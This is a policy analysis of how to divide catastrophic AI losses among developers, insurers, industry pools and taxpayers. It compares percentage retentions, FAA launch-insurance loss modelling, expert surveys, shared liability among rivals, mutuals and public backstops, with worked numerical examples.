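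Using the previous year's figure causes little trouble in insurance, where covered premium grew by about 10% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. It would matter more for a young developer. If its revenue tripled in a year, a retention of 20% of the previous year's revenue would be less than 7% of its current revenue. If its sales collapsed, the retention would be well above 20% of its current revenue.

TRIA also shows how small a deductible can become when the payer can influence the base used to calculate it. The program covers captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. In 2025 captives sold 280 stand-alone terrorism policies under the program, at an average premium of about $1.6 million. At the average price per dollar of cover that the Treasury reports, that premium would buy roughly $1.8 billion of cover. If a captive sold only that one policy and had no affiliated insurers,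 its deductible would be negligible, at about $315,000. The captive would still owe 20% of the loss above that, so a $1.8 billion attack would still cost its owner a lot.

Captives are the part of TRIA most like a developer's retention, because the firm at risk is in effect also the insurer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that an insurance mandate for frontier AI should bar pure captives, which insure only their owners.

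### Insurers do not cause terrorism

TRIA's deductible falls on insurers, who don't run the buildings that terrorists might target. The Treasury does not count any part of a loss that the policyholder bears, so the Act sets no retention for the building's owner. Insurers can also pass part of their deductible to reinsurers, who reimbursed about two-thirds of the insured losses from September 11. The deductible divides the cost between the insurance industry and the taxpayer. If it makes anyone more careful, it does so indirectly, by giving insurers a reason to charge more for poorly protected property. That effect must be weak where insurers include terrorism cover at no extra charge.

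A developer decides how to train and test a model and when to release it. A percentage retention would therefore give the company best placed to prevent the harm a reason to do so, a purpose that TRIA's deductible never had. TRIA shows that the government can administer a percentage deductible for more than two decades and that the amounts grow without action by Congress. It provides no evidence on how a developer would respond to a retention of 20% or any other rate.

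### Cover that starts when the developer's money runs out

If the retention should follow ability to pay, it could equal everything the developer has, with outside cover beginning only after the developer's assets were gone. Commentators sometimes attribute this position to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, but his own argument supports only part of it.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, starts from the fact that a developer is judgment-proof for any loss above *K*, the liquidation value of its assets. Compulsory insurance for that part of the loss makes the developer pay an annual premium for a cost it could otherwise ignore. Below *K*, insurance creates moral hazard unless the insurer monitors the developer closely. On this reasoning, insurance should start at *K*.

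Suppose the developer that could raise $5 billion in a crisis must buy $10 billion of insurance. The developer pays first if the insurance covers losses from $5 billion to $15 billion, and last if the insurance covers the first $10 billion. Victims of a very large accident could collect $15 billion either way. But in a $3 billion accident, the developer would pay the full amount under the first arrangement and nothing under the second.

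Weil would make developers buy insurance for the harms that private capital can pay for, with some cost-sharing "that keeps the insured parties exposed," but he does not go as far as requiring them to exhaust their assets first. He mainly wants insurers to take over judging developers' safety because an insurer, unlike an auditor paid by the developer, loses money when it misjudges a risk.

Insurers would learn little from cover that began only after a large developer had failed, because there would be almost no claims. Weil expects extreme, very unlikely catastrophes to have little effect on premiums, because insurers, like developers, could not pay for them. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private pool of capital could cover. For losses too large to insure, he suggests that developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. He also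 cites the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a model for a public backstop, with a cap that Congress could set to match the danger.

The exhausted-assets rule would spare Congress from choosing a percentage. But it would give a developer a reason to keep its assets low, for example by paying cash out to shareholders or holding its models in a thinly funded company. It would also make victims wait while a court worked out what the developer was worth.

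### Size and risk

Critics of a percentage object that a company's size is a poor measure of the danger it creates. A small laboratory might release a model that helps people design pathogens, while a far larger company sells customer-service software. A percentage of revenue would give the larger company the larger retention. TRIA has the same weakness. An insurer of suburban warehouses and an insurer of Manhattan office towers have the same deductible if they earn the same covered premium.

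The argument for making retentions grow with company size is that size indicates how much a company can pay. Suppose each of two developers has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $30 billion accident. The expected cost to society is $30 million a year per developer. With a retention of $0.5 billion, a developer's own expected cost is $0.5 million a year, and with a retention of $10 billion it is $10 million. Because the two are equally dangerous, both should ideally have the $10 billion retention. But if only one of them could pay that much, the other would have a smaller retention because of what it can pay, even though it is no safer.

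The better argument for a retention that grows with the company is that $500 million is tiny next to the harm from a catastrophe, and a giant company could pay for much more of that harm. People often argue instead that a giant company would ignore a $500 million retention because the sum is tiny next to its revenue. But a company that wants to maximize profit should spend up to $0.5 million to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million, however rich it is.

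If the percentage is meant to reflect ability to pay, its base should include the whole company, even businesses unrelated to frontier AI, such as advertising or cloud. TRIA instead bases its deductible only on premium from the covered lines, which ties it more closely to the business that could produce the loss. A conglomerate with a small AI division would have a very large retention if the whole company counted, but a small one if only the AI division did.

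Neither base solves the problem of the small but dangerous laboratory. At 20% of revenue, the start-up with $200 million of sales would bear only the first $40 million of losses from a catastrophe. Insurers, other developers or the government would have to pay the rest, and they could not estimate that amount from the start-up's revenue.

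## The case for an amount set by modelled loss

A small laboratory can still be dangerous, so the amount a developer must bear should depend on the danger it poses rather than its size. A regulator could estimate the damage that each developer's systems might plausibly do and require the developer to cover losses up to that level. The government would pay only for losses above that level, which would be too unlikely for a company to plan for.

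On this view, foreseeable accidents are a cost of doing business, like wages or electricity, and the company that profits from an activity should pay for them. Taxpayers cover only the very unlikely losses beyond that, because no private firm can hold enough money for every conceivable disaster. A flat $500 million gives the largest subsidy to the most dangerous developer, whose losses are most likely to exceed that sum. If the amount rose with each developer's modelled losses, every developer would leave the public with the same small chance of having to pay. A developer could also lower its amount by making its systems safer, whereas an amount based on revenue falls only when the company sells less.

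The United States has sized insurance for commercial space launches in this way since 1988.

### How the FAA sizes launch insurance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries. For each one it calculates a maximum probable loss (MPL), and the company must insure itself against claims up to that amount or show that it can pay them in some other way.

In the government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions* describes the MPL as the largest loss from injury or property damage that one can reasonably expect from the activity. It then gives "reasonably expected" a numerical meaning. For members of the public, a loss counts if it has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. For government property, and for government workers involved in the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. In symbols,

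MPL = the largest *x* for which P(*L* ≥ *x*) ≥ *p*,

where *L* is the loss from one launch and *p* is the threshold. A smaller *p* brings rarer and larger accidents into the requirement, so the company needs more insurance.

The FAA (2021) told Congress that it finds the MPL by simulating thousands of accidents, covering every moment at which the rocket could fail and every way it could then behave. For each accident, the software calculates where the fragments land and how many people they kill or seriously injure. Each accident also has a probability, and adding up these probabilities gives the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA calls this curve a risk profile and produces a similar one for property damage. It values each casualty at $3 million.

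A hypothetical launch has a 1-in-a-million chance of at least 10 casualties and a 1-in-10-million chance of at least 25. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, the casualty part of its MPL is 25 × $3 million, or $75 million. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it would be $30 million. The FAA also examines the average number of casualties, but this cannot replace the MPL calculation. A 1-in-a-million chance of 10 casualties has the same average as a 1-in-100,000 chance of one casualty, but the accident with 10 casualties would cost ten times as much.

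The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* also caps the cover a company needs at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or less if the world insurance market offers less at reasonable cost. The $500 million cap isn't automatically adjusted for inflation. It would be almost $1.4 billion today if it had kept up with consumer prices since 1988.

Above the insurance comes a federal layer of $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today.

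| Part of the third-party loss | Who pays | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the MPL | The launch company's insurers | At most $500 million |
| The next layer | The federal government, if Congress provides the money | Roughly $4 billion |
| Everything above | The launch company or whoever else is liable | No limit |

If a launch with $100 million of insurance caused $6 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $100 million, the government would pay $4 billion, and the company would owe the remaining $1.9 billion. A launch company becomes liable again once the federal money runs out, unlike a nuclear operator, whose liability is capped by Price-Anderson.

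The maximum probable loss (MPL) sets the attachment point, above which the government pays. Launch companies do not retain the losses below that point, because the required insurance covers them, as it does in the nuclear primary layer. This insurance costs about 1% of the amount of cover, according to *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A company that buys full cover therefore pays almost nothing toward a small accident, but could still go bankrupt in an enormous one.

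### When the federal layer pays

The federal promise is more specific than the one for large nuclear reactors, although Congress still has to approve the money. If a court finds that claims may exceed the required insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate must then consider it within 60 days under rules that limit debate to 10 hours and forbid amendments. The law's general limit on payments rises with inflation, but its $1.5 billion cap on a plan for a single accident has no stated adjustment.

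The government does not pay for harm from willful misconduct. It can join in the defense of a claim. The eCFR's *§ 440.19 United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* requires FAA approval for any settlement that uses public money.

Another clause of that regulation would be risky in an AI statute. Under it, if insurers customarily exclude a type of claim and cover isn't available at reasonable rates, the government pays without waiting for losses to exceed the required insurance. For rockets, this fills a gap in otherwise broad policies. But insurers already exclude AI damage from many corporate policies, so the same clause could reduce the attachment point to zero for much of the harm an AI backstop is meant to cover.

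The federal layer is temporary. It covers licenses for which the FAA receives a complete application by September 30, 2028, according to the current text in PolicyRisk's *§50915 Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. Congress has extended the deadline nine times since 1999.

The required insurance averaged about $99 million per launch in 2012. Requirements were still often around $100 million twelve years later, according to the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), written by a panel drawn mainly from the space and aviation industries. When GAO reported, no third-party claim had exceeded a company's insurance, and the FAA told Congress that no launch or reentry had injured a third party.

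If the FAA's model is right and the MPL is below the ceiling, taxpayers bear very little risk. The chance of any federal payment is then less than 1 in 10 million per launch. Even if every payment used the full $4 billion, the average cost to the public would be under $400 per launch.

### Disputes over the FAA's model

GAO has questioned the model for more than a decade. In 2012 it found that the FAA had used the same method since 1988 without asking outside experts to review it. Risk modelers and insurance officials called the method outdated. The FAA answered that it was reasonable and conservative, and that a more sophisticated one would cost both the agency and the launch companies more. The FAA agreed that a review could help, and had been funding research on a replacement since 2003.

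Under its old method, the FAA estimated the area that debris would hit, multiplied it by the population density, and applied a factor of 1.5 near the launch site for fires and collapsing buildings. It then added half the cost of the casualties to allow for property damage. By 2016 the FAA had replaced this method with simulations of individual accidents.

GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reported that the old casualty counts had probably been too high, because they assumed an unrealistic accident, and that the figure of $3 million per casualty was probably too low. The FAA corrected the counts, which tended to reduce the insurance that companies needed, but it has not raised the dollar figure, which would increase it. Making only the first correction shifts risk to the taxpayer.

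The FAA chose $3 million in 1988 as a cautious figure, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transportation accident. Adjusting for consumer price inflation alone would raise it to more than $8 million today. A study commissioned by the FAA recommended $5 million to $6 million, which would roughly double the $75 million in the hypothetical launch. The agency told GAO in January 2025 that it was still deciding whether to change the figure. A modelled amount can therefore become outdated just as a fixed one can, and fewer people will notice because the old number is inside a calculation.

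GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the FAA had changed its model without checking whether 1 in 10 million was still the right threshold for dividing losses between companies and the public. The FAA also had not estimated the effect on premiums or on the government's potential costs, and had consulted insurers and launch companies only to a limited extent. It agreed to address these issues, but cited scarce resources and missing data, and postponed the work while it rewrote its licensing rules.

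The industry panel considered the threshold in 2024 and recommended 1 in a million, which would reduce the required insurance. It wanted to keep the figure of $3 million per casualty. It argued that requirements of $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable and probably impossible to meet across the whole industry. In 2012, insurance representatives had told GAO that the market could generally provide up to $500 million per launch. Both claims may be right, since companies now launch far more often and insurers may not want to commit that much each time. But many of the panel's members stood to save money from a lower requirement.

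The FAA planned to finish its response by April 2026. GAO has since closed only its recommendation about choosing software, after the FAA settled in May on one tool for all launches. The three recommendations about thresholds, costs and consultation remain open.

The panel complained more strongly about secrecy, because the FAA refused it full access to the reports of the contractor that runs the simulations. If launch companies cannot see how the FAA calculates their requirement, they cannot easily work out which change of design or location would lower it. Secrecy would weaken the incentive for AI developers too, and it might be harder to avoid, because a regulator would have good reason to withhold some details of dangerous capabilities.

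### The same rule applied to AI

The FAA can use physics and population maps to estimate roughly where a rocket's debris would fall and who lives below, and the number of people a rocket can hit is limited. Experts do not agree on an equivalent limit for AI damage, so the modelled loss depends heavily on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

As an illustration, suppose the chance that a developer causes a loss above *x* billion dollars in a given year is

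P(*L* > *x*) = 0.01 × *x*^(−*a*).

The chance of a loss above $1 billion is then 1% a year. The exponent *a* controls the tail, meaning the chances of much larger losses. If *a* = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely. If *a* = 1.5, it is about 32 times less likely. Setting the chance equal to a threshold *p* and solving for the loss gives

*x* = (0.01 / *p*)^(1/*a*).

| Yearly threshold | Amount if *a* = 1 | Amount if *a* = 1.5 |
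|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion | $464 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 trillion | $2.15 trillion |

These figures are hypothetical, not estimates of the actual risk from AI. They show what the launch threshold would require of any activity with a tail of this shape. At 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to cover either $2.15 trillion or $100 trillion, the second of which is most of the world's annual economic output.

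The comparison is a little unfair, because the FAA applies its threshold to each launch and the AI example applies it to a whole year. If companies made 200 launches a year, a 1-in-10-million chance per launch would add up to about 1 in 50,000 a year. But even that annual threshold would give an amount of $500 billion with *a* = 1 and $63 billion with *a* = 1.5.

Congress would have to add a ceiling, as it did for launches, and the ceiling would then set the amount. Making a developer's systems safer would often leave that amount unchanged. Suppose a second developer is 100 times safer than the first, so that its chance of causing a loss above $1 billion is 1 in 10,000 a year. At the 1-in-10-million threshold, its modelled amount would be $1 trillion with *a* = 1 or $100 billion with *a* = 1.5. Under a $10 billion ceiling, both developers would have to cover $10 billion, just as they would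 if the regulator had set a fixed sum without a model.

A looser threshold would give the model more influence over the amount. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the first developer's amount would be $10 billion with *a* = 1 and $4.6 billion with *a* = 1.5. But the public would then accept a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, for each developer, of paying for a catastrophe, and that chance is hard to call remote.

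The remainder may also be expensive. With *a* = 1, the expected loss is about $23 million a year in each of the bands from $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and $100 billion to $1 trillion, because losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely. Without an upper limit, the public layer's expected cost would be infinite. With *a* = 1.5, the same three bands cost about $14 million, $4 million and $1.4 million a year, so most of the expected cost falls on the private layers.

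Whether the public takes on a small part of the risk or most of it depends on which of those two exponents is used, and experience will not soon show which is right. Five developers like the first one would cause a loss above $1 billion about once every 20 years. At that rate, collecting even 30 such losses would take about 600 years, and the technology would have changed beyond recognition by then.

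Congress could still use a model to estimate how often the public would pay if the attachment point were set at an amount developers can afford. In this illustration, an attachment point of $500 million would leave taxpayers with a 2% to 3% chance per developer of having to pay each year. At $15.5 billion, the private total for large nuclear reactors, the chance would be between 1 in 6,100 and 1 in 1,550. The range is wide, but a legislature could use it to compare two attachment points or to see how much risk a low one shifts to the public.

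### Scenario exercises

Even a rough model needs estimates of how much different AI disasters would cost. In an August essay, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest getting these estimates from insurers, through an exercise like one the Treasury already runs for terrorism.

Each year, the Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost. All but the smallest insurers in the federal terrorism program have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash, the types of buildings affected and an assumption about how quickly cloud service returns. They then estimate their total losses, the portion within their deductibles and the amount the government would owe.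 A separate company combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see individual insurers' figures. One modelled attack on nuclear plants produced losses above $240 billion, more than twice the program's annual cap.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes. They estimate that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Insurers already know how to estimate damage from a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, and much of that knowledge should apply when AI is the cause. Lloyd's of London runs its own disaster scenarios, but only 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more insurers in the Treasury's 2017 exercise. Trout and colleagues also recommend that the Federal Insurance Office commission AI scenarios.

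The essay concedes that AI disasters could be much larger than a typical terrorist attack, and that one could set off others. It argues that the government should experiment anyway, because people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. It predicts that the discipline of underwriting will calm exaggerated fears as well as identify real dangers.

To set an attachment point by MPL, the regulator needs both the cost of an event and its likelihood. The exercise would supply only the cost, because insurers must assume the event has happened. The Treasury would also have to ask about total damage, since an estimate of what insurers would owe could be low simply because their policies exclude AI. And an annual exercise might fall out of date between rounds. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows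 eightfold in a year.

### A survey that rewards honesty

Experts, including the developers, could supply the missing probabilities. Developers know the most about their systems but have a reason to play down the danger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to pay them for honest estimates.

The survey is part of a plan for a mandatory government indemnity program. The program would cover every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of computing operations adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Before each large training run, the developer would pay a premium based on risk, and the government would take on the disaster risks that private insurers cannot bear. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and the survey would provide estimates of how likely they are for a model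 of a given size. Modelled loss would therefore set the developer's premium rather than its retention, although the same estimates could be used to set either.

The survey uses a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer to each question and also predict how everyone else will answer. They earn money when their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The basic score is

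ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share).

Suppose the survey asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster within five years. The respondents predict that 20% will answer yes, but 30% do. Each person who answered yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, and everyone else scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

The rule rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who has seen a worrying test result will suspect that other experts have seen something similar, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. That makes "yes" their best answer. Nobody has to wait for a disaster to find out who was right, and developers can reveal how dangerous they think their models are without disclosing the secrets behind that judgment.

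Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they have nothing else to gain from their answers and expect most others to be honest. A developer could gain a lower fee by playing down the risk. If that would save it $5 million, a $50,000 survey prize will not persuade it to be honest. Trout suggests making the prizes much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Under the second remedy, a developer's answers would influence only its rivals' fees, so it could gain by exaggerating the risk. Trout would also make independent experts the large majority of respondents, which would dilute false answers in either direction.

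Developers could still agree among themselves to give low answers. Trout would fine them heavily for this and reward whistleblowers. The scoring also depends on respondents predicting other people's answers from their own private knowledge, so a recent poll of the same experts would undermine it. Trout would bar participants from conducting one shortly before the government's survey, but this problem is harder to police than collusion because outsiders can publish polls too, and researchers already survey AI experts about extreme risks.

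The scoring rule also can't ensure that experts are right, since they may honestly share the same mistake and their payments never depend on what later happens. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Testing matters most for the rarest disasters, where people have little experience to help them tell a 1-in-100,000 chance from a 1-in-10,000 chance.

A small error of that kind could move the required amount enormously. Suppose the Treasury's exercise and the expert survey together produced three hypothetical disasters:

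| Loss | Yearly chance | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 in 200 | 0.521% |
| $50 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 0.021% |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to cover $50 billion. If the experts raised their estimate of the chance of the largest disaster to 1 in 10,000 the next year, the amount would rise to $1 trillion. Neither a developer nor its insurers could plan for a requirement that might rise twentyfold because of one survey answer.

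## The case for exhausting industry money first

Several proposals start from the idea that taxpayers should pay last for a trillion-dollar disaster. A legislature can decide this without knowing how likely such a disaster is. Developers would pay together until they had paid all they reasonably could, and public money would be used only after that, if at all. Supporters think this is fair because developers keep the profits from AI. They also expect shared costs to make developers watch one another.

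### Making rivals pay the remainder

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, every other frontier developer must help pay the rest. State guaranty funds work this way in insurance. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its policyholders. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* adds that if commercial catastrophe insurance became available, it would raise the point at which rivals start to pay.

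In the simplest version, rivals pay only after the responsible developer has nothing left, so the developer's retention is everything it has. This adds little moral hazard, because a developer that loses everything either way gains nothing when its rivals compensate the victims.

However, the bankrupt developer might be the company best able to contain the damage, and a less careful company or a foreign competitor could acquire its staff and technology. Friedman therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or a decision by a designated authority. These would leave the developer with less at stake, since a developer that could raise $5 billion would risk only $1 billion if its rivals started paying at that point. To restore some of its incentive to be careful, the law could treat the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay,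 or restrict its access to government grants.

Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits, also uses formulas to decide what each bank owes. If four rivals with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 had to cover $10 billion, they would owe $4 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion. If the riskiest had cut its score to 20, it would owe $2.5 billion.

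But the suggested inputs mostly measure size. A developer could lower its score by selling less or training a smaller model, but not by improving its safety team. The formula would need to include some measure of precautions to reward them.

The law would also need a ceiling on what each rival owes. Five developers that could each raise $5 billion could pay $25 billion in total. In the $30 billion accident, with no insurance, the responsible developer would pay $5 billion and each of the other four would owe $6.25 billion. That would bankrupt the whole industry and still leave victims $5 billion short.

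### Liability with no public layer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026, provides no public money. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would owe damages even if they had been careful. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

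The $1 billion figure is a trigger rather than a retention. If a model caused $900 million in property damage and no other harm, its developer would owe nothing under the bill, though it might under other laws. If the damage were $1.1 billion, the developer would owe the full $1.1 billion.

The bill puts no limit on damages. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance or show that they could pay. It caps only the civil penalties that a state attorney general can seek, at $5 million per violation, and that cap doesn't apply when the harm involves critical infrastructure.

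Liability under the bill is "joint and several," so victims could collect the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, which could include the company that trained the original model and another that fine-tuned it. Developers that had no part in the model would owe nothing. If a single developer caused the $30 billion accident and could raise only $5 billion, $25 billion would go unpaid.

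One clause in the bill could make the shortfall worse by voiding developers' liability insurance. To stop developers from pushing liability onto their customers, the bill voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a developer for liability under the act, and a liability insurance policy is such a contract. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since the problem described in the bill's findings is business contracts, not insurance. But a legislature that wants developers to be insured should add an explicit exception.

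### A mutual that collects in advance

Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, which would also enforce safety standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage frontier risks, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so they have a commercial interest in the market they want to build.

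Trout set out a more detailed design in 2025. Congress would require a few leading developers to each carry perhaps $2 billion or more of liability cover for named catastrophes, including those involving biological weapons or critical infrastructure. Conversations with insurers suggested that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year, if insurers would sell it.

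Trout expects that gap in the market to push developers to form a mutual insurer, which could charge less because it would return surpluses to its members. If they did not form one, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers must offer the cover, probably at a higher price.

Members of a mutual elect its board, which would give developers some say over one another's conduct. Trout thinks this matters even if every developer means well. If five developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would make the mistake.

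A mutual would differ sharply from Friedman's simplest rule because it would pay claims while the responsible developer was still solvent. The developer's retention could therefore be as small as an ordinary deductible. A $2 billion policy would cover less than 7% of a $30 billion accident, so a mutual of that size would do more to police developers than to reduce the need for public money. Trout and colleagues accordingly treat a mutual and a government backstop as complementary.

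### Stetler's three tiers

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) also proposes combining private, shared and public money. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare extreme events. Developers would have to meet eligibility criteria that could change with the technology.

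As outlined, the tiers depend on the type of loss, and no dollar amount separates an industry loss from a federal one. This could put the attachment point well below where supporters of industry-first payment want it. If the pool covers only ordinary losses, federal money might start at the first catastrophe, even though developers could still afford to pay much more. A pool that pays frequent claims may also have little left for a large one. Stetler's precedents include nuclear power, crop insurance and medical malpractice, which support using shared or public money more clearly than they support any particular boundary between the two.

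### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

Nuclear operators can afford a large industry layer because they divide it among about 95 reactors. There are far fewer frontier developers. The table compares equal shares for three hypothetical AI layers, the first two of which match the older and current sizes of the nuclear layer.

| Industry layer | Each of 95 reactors | Each of five developers | Each of four, if the responsible developer fails |
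|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | $137 million | $2.6 billion | $3.25 billion |
| $15 billion | $158 million | $3 billion | $3.75 billion |
| $25 billion | $263 million | $5 billion | $6.25 billion |

The responsible developer is the one most likely to default, so the last column, which assumes that the other developers cover the missing share, is more realistic after a catastrophe. If the law instead fixed each developer's contribution at $2.6 billion, one default would shrink the $13 billion layer to $10.4 billion. The government would then have to start paying at a loss $2.6 billion lower, or victims would bear that amount themselves. With 95 equal contributors, one default would remove only about 1% of the money.

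If retention and insurance cover the first $2 billion of the $30 billion accident, a $13 billion industry layer above them would leave the public to pay half the loss. A $25 billion layer would reduce the public's share to $3 billion.

### Can rivals police one another?

A small pool gives each member a stronger reason to watch the others. Suppose one developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of leaving $10 billion for its rivals to pay. If four rivals split the bill equally, each would expect to lose $2.5 million a year. If 94 companies split it, each would expect to lose about $106,000 and might leave the monitoring to the others.

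Still, $2.5 million a year would pay for some audits and little more. Friedman hopes shared liability will also ease the race to release models first, by giving developers a reason to agree on safety practices and share tools for detecting dangerous behavior. But giving up a lead over competitors could cost a developer far more than $2.5 million, so at these odds shared liability is more likely to lead to inspections than to delayed releases.

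Experts disagree about whether retrospective premiums led nuclear operators to police each other. Reddy, in a commentary on AI liability, argues that the premiums gave every operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety and helped bring about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants for the industry. Trout points out that operators had been liable for such premiums since 1975 but created an effective self-regulatory body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The timing supports Trout, because claims from that accident never reached the industry layer, so the operators organized without having paid for anyone else's accident. Damage to their shared reputation and the threat of tougher regulation probably influenced them more.

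INPO has real power over plant operators. They must belong to it to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that insures members' own plants, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information about the company to the NRC. But peer pressure can also hide problems. After the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, evidence of poor practices at both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity.

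Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay a model could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably survive the "rule of reason," under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Congress could remove the doubt with an exemption. It should cover safety standards and incident reviews but not prices or customers, and a regulator should see the results so that members cannot bury them. A mutual could also employ its own inspectors, so that developers need not share secrets with one another.

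The White House has shown some support for cooperation. In October, it and several leading AI companies released a voluntary commitment that points toward self-regulation, according to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). A mutual could also raise a careless member's premium or refuse it coverage.

### When every member is weak at once

An industry layer works only if the other members can pay after one of them has caused a disaster. In AI, the same disaster could damage them all. Customers might abandon AI products, regulators might suspend similar models, and investors might refuse to lend. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those run by other operators.

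Cyber insurers already face simultaneous claims (FDD 2026), but an AI mutual would face the added difficulty that its policyholders are also its owners. If four surviving developers could each raise $5 billion in normal times but only $2 billion after a catastrophe, together they would have $8 billion for a layer that needs $13 billion.

The best reply is to collect the money beforehand and invest it outside the AI industry. A mutual can do this. Under Friedman's proposal, rival developers would owe nothing until after the accident, though they could choose to prepare. But a fund takes time to build. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, they would need 13 years to accumulate $13 billion, ignoring interest and claims. To reach that sum in three years, each would have to pay about $870 million a year.

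Congress could set a low attachment point at first and raise it as the fund grew. That would expose taxpayers more in the early years, when nobody has much experience with the risk, but it would avoid relying on money the fund might not have.

### What a small developer should owe

If developers split a $13 billion layer equally, each share would be 5% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, but 13 years' revenue for a start-up that takes in $200 million. Equal shares would keep almost any new company out of the frontier market.

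Trout would apply the mandate only to developers at the very frontier. Trout suggests that if smaller developers had to join, their required cover could depend on how much AI activity they carry out. If four developers with $50 billion of revenue shared the $13 billion layer with the start-up in proportion to revenue, the start-up would owe about $13 million and each of the others about $3.25 billion.

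The large developers would then pay almost the whole bill for any disaster the start-up caused, and they would reasonably want a say in how it operated. They could also use that influence to exclude a competitor. Friedman suggests that a mutual offer basic cover to any company that meets minimum safety standards and more cover to those that take extra precautions. If membership were compulsory, a rejected company should also be able to appeal to a regulator, so that the largest developers don't decide who can compete with them.

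### Whether the government could refuse to pay

People who want no public layer must assume that the government would stay out after a catastrophe. One objection, which Trout also made in 2024, is that no promise to stay out is credible, because the government's incentives change after an accident. Before one, the government has reason to announce that it won't step in, because developers will be more careful if they believe it. Afterward, refusing can no longer prevent the accident and only leaves the victims without help. Developers can foresee that the government will reverse its position, so the announcement does little to influence them.

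According to Trout's 2025 article, government help could take forms other than a bailout, including emergency containment, relief for victims, and favorable loans or contracts that help the industry recover. The government would face the most pressure to help if the disaster were huge and it considered the industry essential. AI increasingly meets the second condition. Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch.

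If this is right, leaving a backstop out of the law lets a frightened Congress choose the attachment point after an accident, with no guarantee that it will be high. After a $30 billion accident for which the industry had paid $13 billion, Congress might cover all or part of the remaining $17 billion, or even costs that developers could have paid themselves. An advance commitment would avoid an improvised bailout. Carpenter and colleagues, writing in AI Frontiers, see this advantage in the terrorism program.

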